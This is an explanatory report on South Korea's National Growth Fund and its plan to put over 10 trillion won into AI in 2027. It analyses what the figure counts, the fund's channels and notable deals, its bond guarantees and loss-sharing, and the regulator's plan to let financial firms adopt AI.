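# South Korea's plan to put over 10 trillion won into AI in 2027 through the National Growth Fund

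## The December 2026 announcement and the fund behind it

The National Growth Fund is a South Korean programme that lends to high-tech companies, buys shares in them and helps pay for the infrastructure they need. The government launched it on 11 December 2025 with a target of 150 trillion won over five years, about $113 billion at the exchange rate of December 2026. State-guaranteed bonds are to supply half of the money and private investors the other half. Yonhap, the country's main news agency, translates the fund's name as the Public Growth Fund; the word *gungmin* in the Korean name can mean the nation or its people.

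The Financial Services Commission (FSC), the government body that makes financial policy and regulates banks, insurers and markets, oversees the fund. The state-owned Korea Development Bank (KDB) runs the public half and houses the secretariat.

On 1 December 2026 the FSC, chaired by Lee Eog-weon, said the fund would invest more than 10 trillion won ($7.55 billion) in AI-related sectors during 2027. The fund had provided more than 8 trillion won through the end of November 2026, according to *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026), a Yonhap story published by The Korea Herald. *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026), published by iNews24, gives the same two figures and describes the recipients as the AI industry and its infrastructure.

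The 8 trillion won covers only eleven months of 2026. At the same pace, the full year would come to about 8.7 trillion won, making the rise to 10 trillion about 15%, compared with 25% if the eleven-month figure is used. The 15% is a rough estimate because both totals are reported as "more than" the stated amount. Yonhap describes the 8 trillion as "direct investment and financial supports", so "invest" here covers more than buying shares.

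Neither report splits the 10 trillion won by sector, though a headline in the newspaper Financial News that day mentioned five core targets for the money. The figure is narrower in scope than the one the FSC gave in July. *국민성장펀드, '피지컬AI' 마중물 된다…올해 16조 금융지원* (한, 2026) reported that the FSC promised then to provide about 16 trillion won in 2026 for six sectors that ranged from AI and chips to defence.

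### The plan for AI in finance

Lee presented the figure at a meeting with the finance industry, held at the institute that runs South Korea's interbank payment networks. Most of the meeting was about how banks, insurers and card companies may use AI themselves. Lee argued that because finance depends so heavily on data, it stands to gain more from AI than any other industry and is also unusually easy for AI to replace. 박 and 김 (2026) reported in *선진국은 AI 검증·활용 동시 진행… 금융권 AX 제도화 시급* that the FSC supported the claim about replacement with a 2024 study by the consultancy Accenture, which ranked banking, insurance and capital markets as the industries most open to replacement.

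Two sets of rules currently hold financial companies back. One is network separation, which requires them to keep their internal computer networks apart from the internet. The government introduced it in 2013, after a cyberattack paralysed the systems of several banks and broadcasters. It has made hacking harder, but it also cuts firms off from cloud services and the strongest AI models, which mostly run on outside servers. The other requires companies to get each customer's consent in advance for each use of their personal credit data. Under the December plan, the FSC will reportedly widen the exemptions from network separation for testing new technology, and lift the rule altogether for firms with strong enough security. It will also reportedly let firms share some customer data with their affiliates and strategic partners.

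Loosening network separation in late 2026 is a bold step, given the recent breaches. Park (2026) reported in *Fighting AI with AI* that between 30 September and early November the authorities learned of 40 security incidents at 37 financial companies, which exposed more than 473,000 records. The FSC argues that defenders need AI too, and in November it promised a plan by the first quarter of 2027 for replacing network separation in phases with an AI-based security framework. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, thinks the regulator should keep some separation, vary its strictness with the importance of the system, and focus less on the deadline and more on each firm's internal controls. Hwang's concerns seem fair, though the FSC has said that better-protected institutions will go first.

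The plan also covers AI agents, programs that carry out transactions for a customer as well as answering questions. 이데일리's *“AI야, 대출이자 줄여줘”…내년부터 계좌이체·금융상품 가입까지* (2026) gives the example of an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether there is enough money for this month's card bill. The assistant checks the bank balance against the amount due, finds spare money in another account and proposes a transfer, which it makes once the worker approves. *'AI가 대신 이체' 내년 1월 실증…금융위, '지급지시업' 신설 추진* (김, 2026) reports that the first tests will start in January 2027 with transfers between a customer's own accounts, and that the FSC will widen them as results come in. The FSC also wants to create a new type of licensed business for firms that order transfers and payments without holding the money.

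South Korean law on electronic payments and consumer protection assumes that a human being is acting. The FSC therefore has to settle who is liable when an agent makes a mistake, how an agent proves its identity, and how much authority a customer has handed over. Firms at the meeting wanted those answers soon. 박 and 김 quoted a card-industry official who feared that the companies behind large language models would take over the relationship with the customer, leaving Korean card companies and retailers to process payments and source goods. Several card companies asked that agents give preference to domestic payment networks, so that the fees stay in the country. (This last request is about protecting revenue, and it would not obviously make anything safer or cheaper for customers.)

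A public-private task force under the FSC's vice chairman starts work in December 2026. Its five groups cover rule changes, AI conduct standards, risk management, security, and the supervised tests.

All of this concerns rules for financial firms, while the 10 trillion won will finance AI companies and infrastructure. Lee connected the two by arguing that finance and AI can drive each other's growth. That may be so, but the fund predates the plan by a year, and the government had other reasons for creating it.

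### Why the government created the fund

The Financial Services Commission (FSC) presented its case for the fund at a public conference in September 2025, three months before the launch. According to the FSC's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), forecasts for that year's economic growth were close to zero, births were low and the population was ageing. Other countries were putting large sums into high-tech industries and raising tariffs to get ahead. Officials concluded that the old sources of growth were weakening and that the state should choose and back large projects in new industries.

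They presented the fund as a successor to the Gyeongbu Expressway between Seoul and Busan, the high-speed telecommunications network, and the country's shift to heavy industry, chemicals and exports. In each case the state chose a priority and directed money towards it. The comparison shows that the FSC wanted the fund to do more than increase the supply of credit.

The fund's second aim was to promote what the FSC calls "productive finance". Korean banks earn much of their income from the gap between deposit and loan rates, and they lend mainly against collateral or guarantees, so young AI companies with few assets to pledge are a poor fit for their lending. The FSC wants banks, pension funds and other investors to take more risk on such companies. It designed the fund partly to attract these investors, with public money absorbing some of the losses first.

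The FSC expected the programme to create up to 125 trillion won of added value in the economy. It made this forecast, which is an upper limit, before the fund had financed any projects. The forecast is a statement of ambition and gives little indication of how much of the investment would have happened without the fund.

By the launch, local governments, companies and ministries had proposed more than 100 projects worth about 153 trillion won, according to the Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025). That total is very close to the size of the fund. It shows that many wanted the money, as expected when some of it is lent at about 2% interest, but it does not show that 153 trillion won of good projects lacked finance.

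AI projects compete for the fund's money with other industries and regional priorities. Besides AI and semiconductors, the fund can invest in biotechnology, vaccines, robotics, hydrogen, rechargeable batteries, displays, future cars and defence, as well as the suppliers and infrastructure around them. It also aims to place at least 40% of its investments outside the Seoul metropolitan area.

The fund is much broader than Yonhap's December story suggests. The story describes it as supporting seven projects over five years, a number that seems to come from the first batch of megaprojects, which are large industrial projects the government has selected for support. The Financial Services Commission's *Annual Work Plan* for 2026 lists seven of these, in AI, semiconductors and batteries, as the fund's first investments.

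### Four channels for the money

The fund provides money to companies in four ways. The FSC planned to supply 30 trillion won a year from 2026, and the amounts for 2026 are one fifth of each five-year total.

| Channel | Five years (trillion won) | 2026 (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct share purchases | 15 | 3 |
| Shares bought through private managers | 35 | 7 |
| Infrastructure | 50 | 10 |
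| Low-interest loans | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 30 |

In a direct purchase, the fund itself becomes a shareholder, for instance when partners set up a new company or build a factory. A direct purchase can also help a technology company buy or merge with another. This is the smallest channel, and the one in which public officials come closest to choosing individual companies.

In the second channel, the public half of the fund and private investors pay into a common pool, which a private manager uses to buy shares in companies. Some pools are for early-stage technology companies. Others are open to ordinary savers, because the FSC wanted the public to share in any profits.

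Infrastructure covers facilities that many companies use, such as industrial complexes and AI data centres. The loans are for individual companies with large equipment or research costs, and their main attraction is the interest rate of about 2%. They would suit a chip maker that wants a new production line. A start-up that trains AI models and has no steady income could hardly take on much debt, so it would do better to sell shares.

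In September 2025 the FSC said that the fund would supply money more as investment than as credit. The plan allots 50 trillion won to the two share-buying channels and the same amount to loans. If infrastructure also counts as investment, the plan has twice as much investment as credit. But builders of data centres and industrial parks often borrow a large part of the cost, and any infrastructure money that the fund lends them would be credit, which would lower that ratio.

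### The planned enlargement to 200 trillion won

On 15 July 2026, seven months after the launch, the FSC proposed to President Lee Jae Myung that the fund grow from 150 to 200 trillion won and its yearly amount from 30 to 40 trillion (강, 2026, *국민성장펀드 200조로 늘려 매년 10조씩 더…우주항공 등도 지원*). Direct share purchases would rise from 3 to 5 trillion won a year, and the fund would open to the space industry and other "future strategic" fields (박, 김 and 이, 2026, *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려 200조… 우주항공 등 미래전략산업도 지원*, Financial News). The increase in direct purchases accounts for 2 of the 10 trillion won that the plan adds each year. It is less clear how the other 8 trillion would be divided among the remaining channels.

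Supplying 40 trillion won a year for five years would total 200 trillion, but the fund planned only 30 trillion for its first year. If it supplies 40 trillion a year from 2027, the total by 2030 will be 190 trillion. To reach 200 trillion by then, it would have to supply an average of 42.5 trillion a year over those four years.

The December figure, which is for 2027 alone, is separate from a similar sum in the July plan. Under that plan, the FSC wants to set up a company called Korea Strategic Technology Partners, with the KDB as one of its main shareholders, to make long-term investments of up to 10 trillion won in technologies of national importance over five years from 2027.

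The enlargement does not appear to have taken legal effect by the December announcement. *이억원 "금리 인상기 대비 국민성장펀드 200조원으로 확대"* (김, 2026) reports that Lee Eog-weon told parliament's annual audit of the government on 8 October that the fund was to grow from 150 trillion won to 200 trillion. Yonhap still called it a 150 trillion won fund on 1 December.

Even so, 류 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드, 내년 13.5조 집행…첨단산업 투자 본궤도* that the FSC adopted an opinion in August on the KDB's request for a state guarantee covering up to 18 trillion won of bonds in 2027. That limit is higher than the 15 trillion won a year that would result from splitting the public half of the original fund evenly over five years. The difference is only weak evidence that the larger fund is already in force, because part of the money is for 2026 projects whose bills fall due in 2027.

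The 10 trillion won promised to AI in December would be a third of the fund's 2027 total if that total is 30 trillion won, or a quarter if it is 40 trillion. At the pace of the first eleven months, AI would receive about 29% of the 30 trillion won planned for 2026, assuming the FSC counts both sums in the same way. If the fund is enlarged for 2027, it could therefore meet its AI target while giving AI a smaller share of its money than in 2026.

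## What the 10 trillion won figure counts

In March 2026, the FSC promised 10 trillion won for AI and semiconductors that year. In December, it promised 10 trillion won for AI in 2027. If the 2027 figure also includes semiconductors, the promised amount has not increased.

Other official figures are in circulation as well, and the meaning of "AI" shifts from one to the next.

| Announced | Trillion won | Period | What the figure covers |
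|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 6 | 2026 | AI |
| December 2025 | 4.2 | 2026 | Semiconductors |
| March 2026 | 10 | 2026 | AI and semiconductors |
| March 2026 | 50 | Five years | AI and semiconductors |
| July 2026 | About 16 | 2026 | AI, robots, future cars, defence, semiconductors, batteries |
| December 2026 | Over 8 | January to November 2026 | AI industry and related infrastructure |
| December 2026 | Over 10 | 2027 | AI industry; chips not mentioned |

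The December 2025 plan is the most useful of these because it lists industries separately. Asia Business Daily (2025), a Korean newspaper, reported that the FSC and other ministries planned to put 6 trillion won into AI, 4.2 trillion into semiconductors and 3.1 trillion into future vehicles, out of a total of just over 30 trillion. The FSC said it would invest more than 30 trillion if there was enough demand.

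Three months later, at a conference on AI chips on 17 March, the FSC's Lee Eog-weon said the fund would invest 50 trillion won in "the AI and semiconductor sectors" over five years, including 10 trillion in 2026. The 10 trillion is almost certainly the 6 trillion and 4.2 trillion from the December plan, added together and rounded. But Pakistan's state news agency, APP, ran a Yonhap story under the headline *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*, which mentions only AI. A reader comparing that headline with the December plan could conclude that AI's allocation had risen from 6 trillion won to 10 trillion.

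The 50 trillion won resembles a figure from April, when the Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) announced "50 trillion-plus" won over five years for high-tech industries in general. The release covered a second batch of megaprojects, which ranged from vaccines to display factories and included one for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a country develops and controls itself. It would be a mistake to add the two figures together or to read the April one as money promised specifically to AI.

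The broadest figure came in July. 이 (2026) reported in *AI로 제조업 대전환… 로봇·반도체 등 6개분야에 16兆 푼다* that about 16 trillion won, roughly half of the fund's money for 2026, would go to "physical AI", meaning AI that senses its surroundings and acts on them, as robots and self-driving cars do. Of the six sectors, AI, semiconductors and future vehicles already had a combined 13.3 trillion won in the December plan. That leaves 2.7 trillion for robots, defence and batteries, so the FSC could have reached 16 trillion without giving AI any more than before.

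The first project under this programme was the expansion of an undersea cable factory. The fund agreed to lend LS Cable & System 80 billion won, half the cost. LS Cable is bringing AI into its production and quality checks as a member of a government-backed alliance, and this was apparently enough for the factory to qualify. The loan may be a good one, but few people would think of it as government investment in AI.

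### Whether the 2027 figure includes chip factories

The March promise of 50 trillion won over five years comes to 10 trillion a year, so the December figure could just be its second instalment. If so, the target for AI and chips is the same in 2027 as in 2026. The FSC was also behind in 2026, with a little over 8 trillion won provided by the end of November against a target of 10 trillion for the year.

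The evidence points the other way, though. iNews24 did not mention chips in its description of the 8 trillion won. This is weak evidence, since reporters shorten things, but an earlier count by the FSC is more telling. According to Digital Today's *FSC steps up sovereign AI drive with advanced industry outreach*, the fund approved eleven projects between January and April 2026, of which four, worth 2 trillion won, supported AI. (The article has 20 trillion won for AI and 84 trillion for all eleven, which must be a slip in translation. Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI* gives a running total of 12.5 trillion won in late May, after 4.14 trillion of new approvals, so the April total was about 8.4 trillion.)

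Early in 2026 the fund also approved a 2.5 trillion won loan for a Samsung chip factory, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Pyeongtaek Plant 5 Selected as National Growth Fund's First Ultra-Low Interest*. The loan is larger than the total the FSC counted as AI for January to April, so the FSC cannot have counted the factory as AI.

The figure probably includes investments in companies that design AI chips, but not in general chip factories. Lee named Rebellions, which designs AI chips, and Upstage, which develops AI models, as examples of the fund's investments in the "AI value chain".

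A rough sum supports this. The 2 trillion won approved by April, the 800 billion for the AI chip designer FuriosaAI in May and the 2.2 trillion for a Hyundai computing project in November come to 5 trillion. Another 3 trillion or so must have come from other AI projects, which is plausible because the fund approved about 20 trillion won between June and November. If the FSC had also counted chips, Samsung's 2.5 trillion and a 530 billion won loan to Doosan, which makes a material for chip circuit boards, would already bring the total to 8 trillion. That would leave almost nothing for other AI or chip projects in those six months, which is hard to believe.

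This evidence is not conclusive, but the 2027 figure probably leaves out general chip factories and is a real increase. The FSC could settle the matter by publishing a list. The figure is two thirds higher than the 6 trillion won planned for AI in 2026, and 15 to 25% higher than what the fund provided that year, depending on what is assumed for December. The first comparison is less informative because the fund had already exceeded the plan by the end of November.

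### The same sum in dollars

Exchange rates make the comparison with March even more confusing for anyone reading in English. Yonhap converted 10 trillion won to $6.7 billion in March and to $7.55 billion in December, a 13% increase, because the won had strengthened from about 1,490 to about 1,325 to the dollar.

The difference has some practical effect. South Korea imports most of the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models, and sellers generally price them in dollars, so 10 trillion won buys more GPUs in December than it did in March, though no more land or Korean engineers' time.

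### AI's share of the fund

*국민성장펀드 7.2조 블라인드 자금 결성…중소·중견기업 투자 탄력* (전, 2026) reports that the fund aims to approve 40 trillion won in 2027, and 이데일리's *국민성장펀드 연 40조로 확대…미래산업에 돈줄 튼다* (2026) gave the same yearly amount in September. AI's share of the 2027 total is therefore a quarter rather than a third.

| | AI (trillion won) | Whole fund (trillion won) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for 2026 | 6 | 30 | 20% |
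| January to November 2026 | Over 8 | 32.37 | About 25% |
| Plan for 2027 | Over 10 | 40 | About 25% |

AI's share for 2026 is lower than the 29% obtained by dividing AI's pace by the planned 30 trillion won, because the fund as a whole also exceeded its plan. From the first eleven months of 2026 to the 2027 target, the AI amount grows by about 25% and the whole fund by about 24%. The December announcement therefore mostly reflects a bigger fund, with little sign that the FSC is shifting it towards AI. The fund did shift towards AI during 2026, when AI's share exceeded the planned 20%.

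If the 2027 figure includes all chips, the combined share of the fund going to AI and semiconductors would fall from a third in the 2026 plan to a quarter in 2027.

Of the 32.37 trillion won approved in 2026, 7.2 trillion is in blind funds, whose private managers choose the investments later. How much of this money will go to AI is not yet known, although three of the seventeen funds focus on AI and semiconductors. Excluding the blind funds raises AI's share of the 2026 approvals to about 32%. That is an upper estimate, since the FSC may have counted some of the blind funds' money in its 8 trillion won figure for AI.

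### Approved and paid-out amounts

All of these totals appear to be amounts the fund's committee has approved. A company may receive the money over several years, so the amount that has reached companies and projects can be much smaller.

Reports of the approved total are hard to reconcile. The committee approved five projects on 26 November, bringing the total to 28.3 trillion won, or 94% of the year's target, according to *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026). But 전 reported a total of 32.37 trillion won for the end of the month, and the committee is very unlikely to have approved another 4 trillion won of projects in four days.

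The blind funds probably explain the difference between the two totals, since all seventeen had finished at least their first round of fundraising by the end of November. The earlier total already included some money for funds of this kind, and the FSC expected the total to pass 30 trillion won once the rest closed. In the later total, the channel for buying shares through private managers stands at 9.76 trillion won, almost exactly what the managers had raised from all sources, public and private. The FSC appears to have added each fund's full size when it closed. If the other three channels did not change in those four days, about 5.7 trillion won of this channel's money was in the total by 26 November and the remaining 4.1 trillion was added after that.

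The FSC reached its 2026 target partly by counting money that had not yet gone to any company. The blind funds raised nearly twice their goal of 3.8 trillion won, a good sign of private interest, but most of the pools were not due to start investing until December. If the blind funds had only met their goal, the whole fund would have stood at about 29 trillion won, just short of its target with a month to go.

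Through the other channels, the committee approved 3.69 trillion won of direct share purchases and 10.61 trillion won of low-interest loans, both more than planned for the full year. Infrastructure reached 8.31 trillion won of a planned 10 trillion.

The FSC does not appear to have published a total for the money paid out so far. The closest figure is a KDB forecast that the public half of the fund will pay out 13.5 trillion won in 2027 on projects from 2026 and 2027. 류 took this number from an opinion the FSC adopted in August on a state guarantee for the bank's bonds. 류 also quoted a finance-industry official who said that how quickly approvals turn into investment matters more than the size of the approvals.

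Private investors pay their part separately. If they pay about as much as the public half, total payments in 2027 will be about 27 trillion won, or two thirds of the 40 trillion that the committee aims to approve. At that ratio, AI projects would receive a little under 7 trillion won in a year when the committee approves 10 trillion for them. This estimate is crude because the share paid within the year depends heavily on which kind of project the committee approves first. A company can buy processors within months, but a data centre takes years to build.

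The forecast also suggests that the 10 trillion won counts approvals rather than payments. If it counted payments, AI would take well over a third of everything the fund pays out in 2027, on the same rough assumption about private money. A quarter of approvals is more in line with AI's share so far, and the FSC has counted approvals all along.

### The Hyundai AI Factory

The largest project the committee approved on 26 November, for 2.2041 trillion won, shows whose money an approved amount can include. Hyundai Motor Group has set up a company called HMG AI Factory to buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to Hyundai Motor, Kia and other group companies, which will use them to develop self-driving cars and robots.

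| Source of money | Shares (billion won) | Loans (billion won) | Total (billion won) | Part of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public half of the fund | 216.0 | 1,000.0 | 1,216.0 | 55% |
| Hyundai affiliates | 224.8 | None | 224.8 | 10% |
| Private lenders | None | 763.3 | 763.3 | 35% |
| Total | 440.8 | 1,763.3 | 2,204.1 | 100% |

The public side supplies 55% of the money. Loans make up four fifths of the financing. The affiliates contribute a tenth of the total, all as equity, which gives them 51% of the company. The total comes to about 110 million won (roughly $83,000) per GPU, which presumably includes servers and networking.

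The FSC counts all 2.2 trillion won as "approved" by the fund. That day's five projects add up to the headline total of 4.3 trillion won only if the 224.8 billion won from Hyundai's own affiliates is included, so part of what the FSC reports as the fund's support for Hyundai comes from Hyundai itself.

Other approvals count only part of a project's cost. 최 (2026), in *AI데이터센터, 10월부터 정책금융 '별도 품목' 분리⋯냉각·전력설비도 포함*, described a loan of 400 billion won that the fund approved in April for Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, to expand a data centre in Sejong and buy GPU servers. The public half of the fund provided 340 billion won of the loan, and the KDB lent the other 60 billion from its own account. The whole project costs 922.1 billion won, and the approved amount excludes the remaining 522 billion, which Naver has to find elsewhere.

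The difference probably comes from how the deals were structured. Hyundai created a new company and the committee approved its entire financing, while Naver borrowed for a data centre it already owned. Two projects of equal cost can add very different amounts to the AI total depending on their deal structure.

The 10 trillion won therefore includes private as well as state money. If the 2027 projects resemble Hyundai's, the fund's public half will supply about 5.5 trillion won. Across all the fund's approvals up to April 2026, the public half supplied a smaller share, 3.9 of 8.4 trillion won, or 46%, after correcting the same tenfold error in Digital Today's *National AI computing centre to get Public Growth Fund investment*. At that rate, the public contribution would be 4.6 trillion won. Private money was always meant to be half of the programme, so the FSC has reason to count it, but "the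 fund will invest 10 trillion won" suggests a larger public commitment.

The Hyundai deal also shows how much the AI total depends on a few large projects. The committee approved it five days before the FSC announced that AI had received over 8 trillion won. If the FSC counted the deal in full, it accounted for about a quarter of that total, and AI funding without it would have been roughly 6 trillion won, in line with the original plan. The deal is also larger than the planned increase from 8 to 10 trillion won.

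More projects of this size could follow. HMG AI Factory is the first part of a 9 trillion won investment by Hyundai at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the west coast. The National AI Computing Center, a public-private data centre in the south-west, had raised 400 billion won of capital by April and planned to borrow up to 2 trillion more, Asia Business Daily reported. A 2 trillion won loan would make up a fifth of the 2027 AI target if it counted toward that year. Whether the FSC meets the target could therefore depend on the dates of one or two committee meetings.

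### A separate code for AI data centres

Some of the uncertainty about what counts as AI comes from how South Korea's public lenders keep records. The KDB, the Industrial Bank of Korea, the Korea Credit Guarantee Fund and others use a shared list of innovative products and industries to decide whether a company qualifies for support and to record how much each field has received. Until the autumn of 2026 the list had no entry for AI data centres. Lenders filed them under related entries such as cloud computing or supercomputing, which made it hard to work out the total that AI data centres had received.

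On 21 September the FSC discussed a revision that gives AI data centres their own code, to take effect in early October. The code can cover GPUs, servers, cooling and power equipment as well as the data centre itself, and it is open to small suppliers as well as large operators. As 최 explained, the lender has to check that the money will go into building or running AI data centres, so a maker of cooling units that borrows for another part of its business would not qualify.

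The code comes with no money, and the FSC set no lending target for it. Borrowers get neither a lower interest rate nor a higher limit. An FSC official said companies might hardly notice the difference, since AI data centres could already get public finance, as Naver's did. The code does make this financing easier to track, and it may lead to more expert reviews of applications.

The code applies to new applications from October 2026, so most data-centre projects that year were classified under the old entries. Unless the lenders reclassify the older loans, recorded lending to AI data centres will jump in 2027 even if actual lending stays the same. The code also covers all the public lenders that use the list, so a total based on it would include money from outside the National Growth Fund.

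## Where the money comes from and who bears the losses

Roughly half of the 10 trillion won for AI will come from the KDB's state-guaranteed bonds, and most of the rest from private investors. The national budget adds about 1 trillion won a year to the fund as a whole, and this money absorbs the first losses in some of the fund's investment pools.

### The guaranteed bonds

The National Assembly created the public half of the programme, the High-Tech Strategic Industry Fund, on 27 August 2025 by amending the law that governs the KDB. The fund's planned size was still changing then. Asia Business Daily's headline was *50 Trillion Won Advanced Industry Fund to Be Established*, but two weeks later the FSC put the size at 75 trillion won. The amendment also raised the limit on the capital that the government can put into the KDB from 30 trillion to 45 trillion won. The government can now add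 more capital if the bank needs it, though raising the limit did not itself provide any money.

The KDB sells bonds to investors, and the High-Tech Strategic Industry Fund uses the proceeds to lend to companies or buy their shares. Loan repayments and share sales should eventually bring in enough to repay the bondholders, but the state has to cover any shortfall. Bond buyers therefore need to consider only whether South Korea will honour its debts, whatever the quality of the AI companies and chip factories being funded, so they accept an interest rate close to that on treasury bonds. A stand-alone fund that bought shares in young AI companies would have to pay a far higher rate and might not be able to borrow at all.

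The plan for 2026 set the interest rate on the fund's low-interest loans at 2 to 3%, about the level of government bonds, Asia Business Daily reported. The fund can break even on these loans only if it pays no more than that on its own bonds. If it borrowed at 4% and lent at 2.5%, it would lose 15 billion won a year on every trillion won of loans, before any defaults. On the 10.61 trillion won of low-interest loans approved by the end of November 2026, the loss would be about 160 billion won a year, assuming that the public half of the fund supplies all of the money.

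Shares create a different problem because bondholders are due interest every year, while an AI start-up may pay its shareholders nothing until it lists on the stock market or another company buys it. In September 2025 the Financial Services Commission said that the KDB would contribute enough to cover the interest on the bonds. At an illustrative rate of 3%, the interest on 75 trillion won would be 2.25 trillion won a year. The state owns the KDB, so this is also a public cost, though it would appear in the bank's accounts rather than in the budget.

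### The 2027 bond plan

The KDB may sell up to 18 trillion won of bonds in 2027, of which 13.5 trillion is for the project payments it has forecast for that year. Another 2.8 trillion would replace maturing bonds and 1.6 trillion would cover cash needs, according to 류. (The parts add up to 17.9 trillion, presumably because of rounding.) The bank may sell less if projects spend their money slowly.

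The 2.8 trillion won for replacing bonds is a little surprising, because the fund opened in December 2025 and any bond it replaces in 2027 can be at most about two years old. The KDB seems to have funded some long-term investments with short-term bonds, so it has to borrow again at the market rate when they mature. If rates have risen by then, the fund's costs will rise while the income from its existing fixed-rate loans stays the same. Lee Eog-weon told parliament in October 2026 that the larger fund was a preparation for a period of rising interest rates.

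The new bonds can run for up to 19 years, and the state guarantees both the principal and the interest. Longer bonds would reduce the need to borrow again, but they would also leave the state liable into the 2040s.

### What the National Assembly decided

On 2 December 2026, the day after the FSC's announcement about AI, the National Assembly passed an 825 trillion won budget for 2027 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. 박 (2026) reported in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* that spending will be 13.3% higher than in the original 2026 budget, a record increase made possible by higher tax revenue from a semiconductor boom.

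The FSC had asked for 1 trillion won for the National Growth Fund, the same amount as in 2026. *금융위, 예산 2배로 껑충.."성장·민생·청년 자산형성 방점* (조 and 박, 2026) said this money would take losses first and so draw in private investors. The Assembly removed 6.2 trillion won from the government's overall proposal and added 10.3 trillion. It is unclear whether the Assembly changed the fund's 1 trillion, though a cut seems unlikely when spending is growing so fast.

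The state guarantee needs separate approval. The KDB must apply to the finance ministry, then the cabinet votes on the guarantee and the Assembly must consent. The Assembly may not have consented by the time it passed the budget, so the 18 trillion won is best treated as a plan. Without the guarantee, the KDB would need other funding for projects the committee has already approved.

Most of the argument over the 2027 budget was about a new Future Fund, which is separate from the National Growth Fund. It will spend extra tax revenue from the chip industry on future growth and regional development. According to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), the government proposed a Future Fund of 162.3 trillion won, while the main opposition party wanted to use the extra revenue to repay debt. The two sides cut the fund's 2027 spending from 45.4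 to 39 trillion won and lowered the share of its spending that the government may adjust without the Assembly's approval from 30% to 20%.

The Assembly has less control over the National Growth Fund. It votes on the budget contribution and the guarantee, but a committee then decides which companies get the money.

### The private half

The FSC says private investors will take part in the fund voluntarily, but they may feel some pressure to do so, since the FSC also supervises the banks and insurers whose money it wants. It promised to apply financial regulations more flexibly to encourage them. That could mean, for example, letting a bank hold less capital against an investment made alongside the fund, which would leave the bank with less capital to absorb losses if the investment failed.

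Private money is not always specially protected. Banks can share a large loan with the fund, as private lenders did in the 2.2 trillion won financing of Hyundai's AI Factory. Suppose the AI Factory company failed, its assets sold for half of what it owed, and all the lenders ranked equally. The public half of the fund would lose 500 billion won on its loan and all 216 billion won it had paid for shares. The private lenders would lose about 382 billion won, and Hyundai's affiliates would lose their 225 billion won investment.

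In this example, the public half would supply 55% of the money and bear 54% of the loss. Its bondholders would still be paid in full.

### The first-loss layer

In some of the investment pools, the state takes on more than its share of the losses by putting money into a first-loss layer, which official documents call a subordinated position. Other investors lose nothing until that layer is used up.

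In a hypothetical fund of 100 billion won, the state supplies a first-loss layer of 20 billion and other investors supply 80 billion. If the fund loses 15%, the state loses 15 billion won and the others get all their money back. If it loses 30%, the state loses its entire 20 billion and the others lose 10 billion, or 12.5% of what they put in.

| Fall in the fund's value | State's loss (billion won) | Other investors' loss (billion won) | Other investors' loss as a share of their money |
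|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 20 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 37.5% |

The layer is a subsidy even if the fund turns out well, just as insurance is worth something to a person whose house never burns down. Suppose the same fund is equally likely to gain or lose 30%, and everyone shares the gains in proportion to what they paid in. The fund's expected return is zero. The other investors either gain 24 billion won or lose 10 billion, so on average they gain 7 billion. The state either gains 6 billion or loses 20 billion, so on average it loses 7 billion. If the state took a smaller share of the gains, as governments sometimes agree to do, the subsidy would be larger.

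The protection varies by fund. In its plan for 2026, the FSC set the layer at up to 20% for the funds it would sell to the public. It allowed up to 40% for an 800 billion won fund that will hold shares in technology companies for more than ten years, because the risks are higher and few private investors will wait that long. The public half of the programme is to supply 75% of that fund's money.

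The 1 trillion won from the budget is far too small to cover the whole programme in this way. It was 3.3% of the 30 trillion won planned for 2026 and will be 2.5% of 40 trillion in 2027, because the fund is growing while the contribution stays the same. Much of the 2026 money also seems to have gone to two uses. The ten-year fund could take up to 320 billion won and the two public offerings 240 billion, which would leave about 440 billion for all the other pools.

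Once the first-loss money runs out, or if there was none, the public half bears the losses on its own loans and shares and still owes its bondholders in full. The guarantee is therefore a much bigger commitment than the budget contribution. If the public half supplies about 5 trillion won of the AI money for 2027 and eventually loses a fifth of it, the loss of about 1 trillion won will be as large as the whole budget contribution to the fund for that year.

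### The two offerings to the public

The FSC planned to sell the public 600 billion won of fund units in 2026. It ended up making two offerings of that size.

The first offering opened on 22 May. The five major banks sold their full allocations that day, and first-day sales across banks and securities firms came to about 87% of the total. The offering sold out in five business days, and the FSC responded by preparing a second, as 한 (2026) reported in *출시 닷새 만에 6000억 '완판'…국민참여성장펀드, 3분기 또 나온다*.

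The state agreed to add 240 billion won of first-loss money to the 1.2 trillion won it hoped to raise from the public in the two rounds. The state's money would make up a sixth of the resulting 1.44 trillion won pool, so savers would lose nothing until the pool had fallen by 16.7%. A 30% fall would cost them 16% of their money. This protection is slightly weaker than in the example above because the state's money is 20% of what savers pay in, but only 16.7% of the whole pool.

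*2차 국민참여성장펀드 6000억원 풀린다···서민 물량 50%로 확대* (박, 2026) sets out the terms of the second offering. Savers cannot withdraw their money for five years. In return, they can deduct up to 18 million won from their taxable income. The managers must put at least 60% of the money into twelve target industries, including chips and batteries, and into related companies. Savers are therefore investing in Korean high-tech companies in general, not just in AI.

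The FSC also wanted the second offering to reach more people on modest incomes. It reserved 300 billion won for them in the first week, up from 120 billion won in May. To qualify, a person had to earn no more than 50 million won a year in wages (about $38,000) or have total taxable income of no more than 38 million won. People who had bought in May could not buy again.

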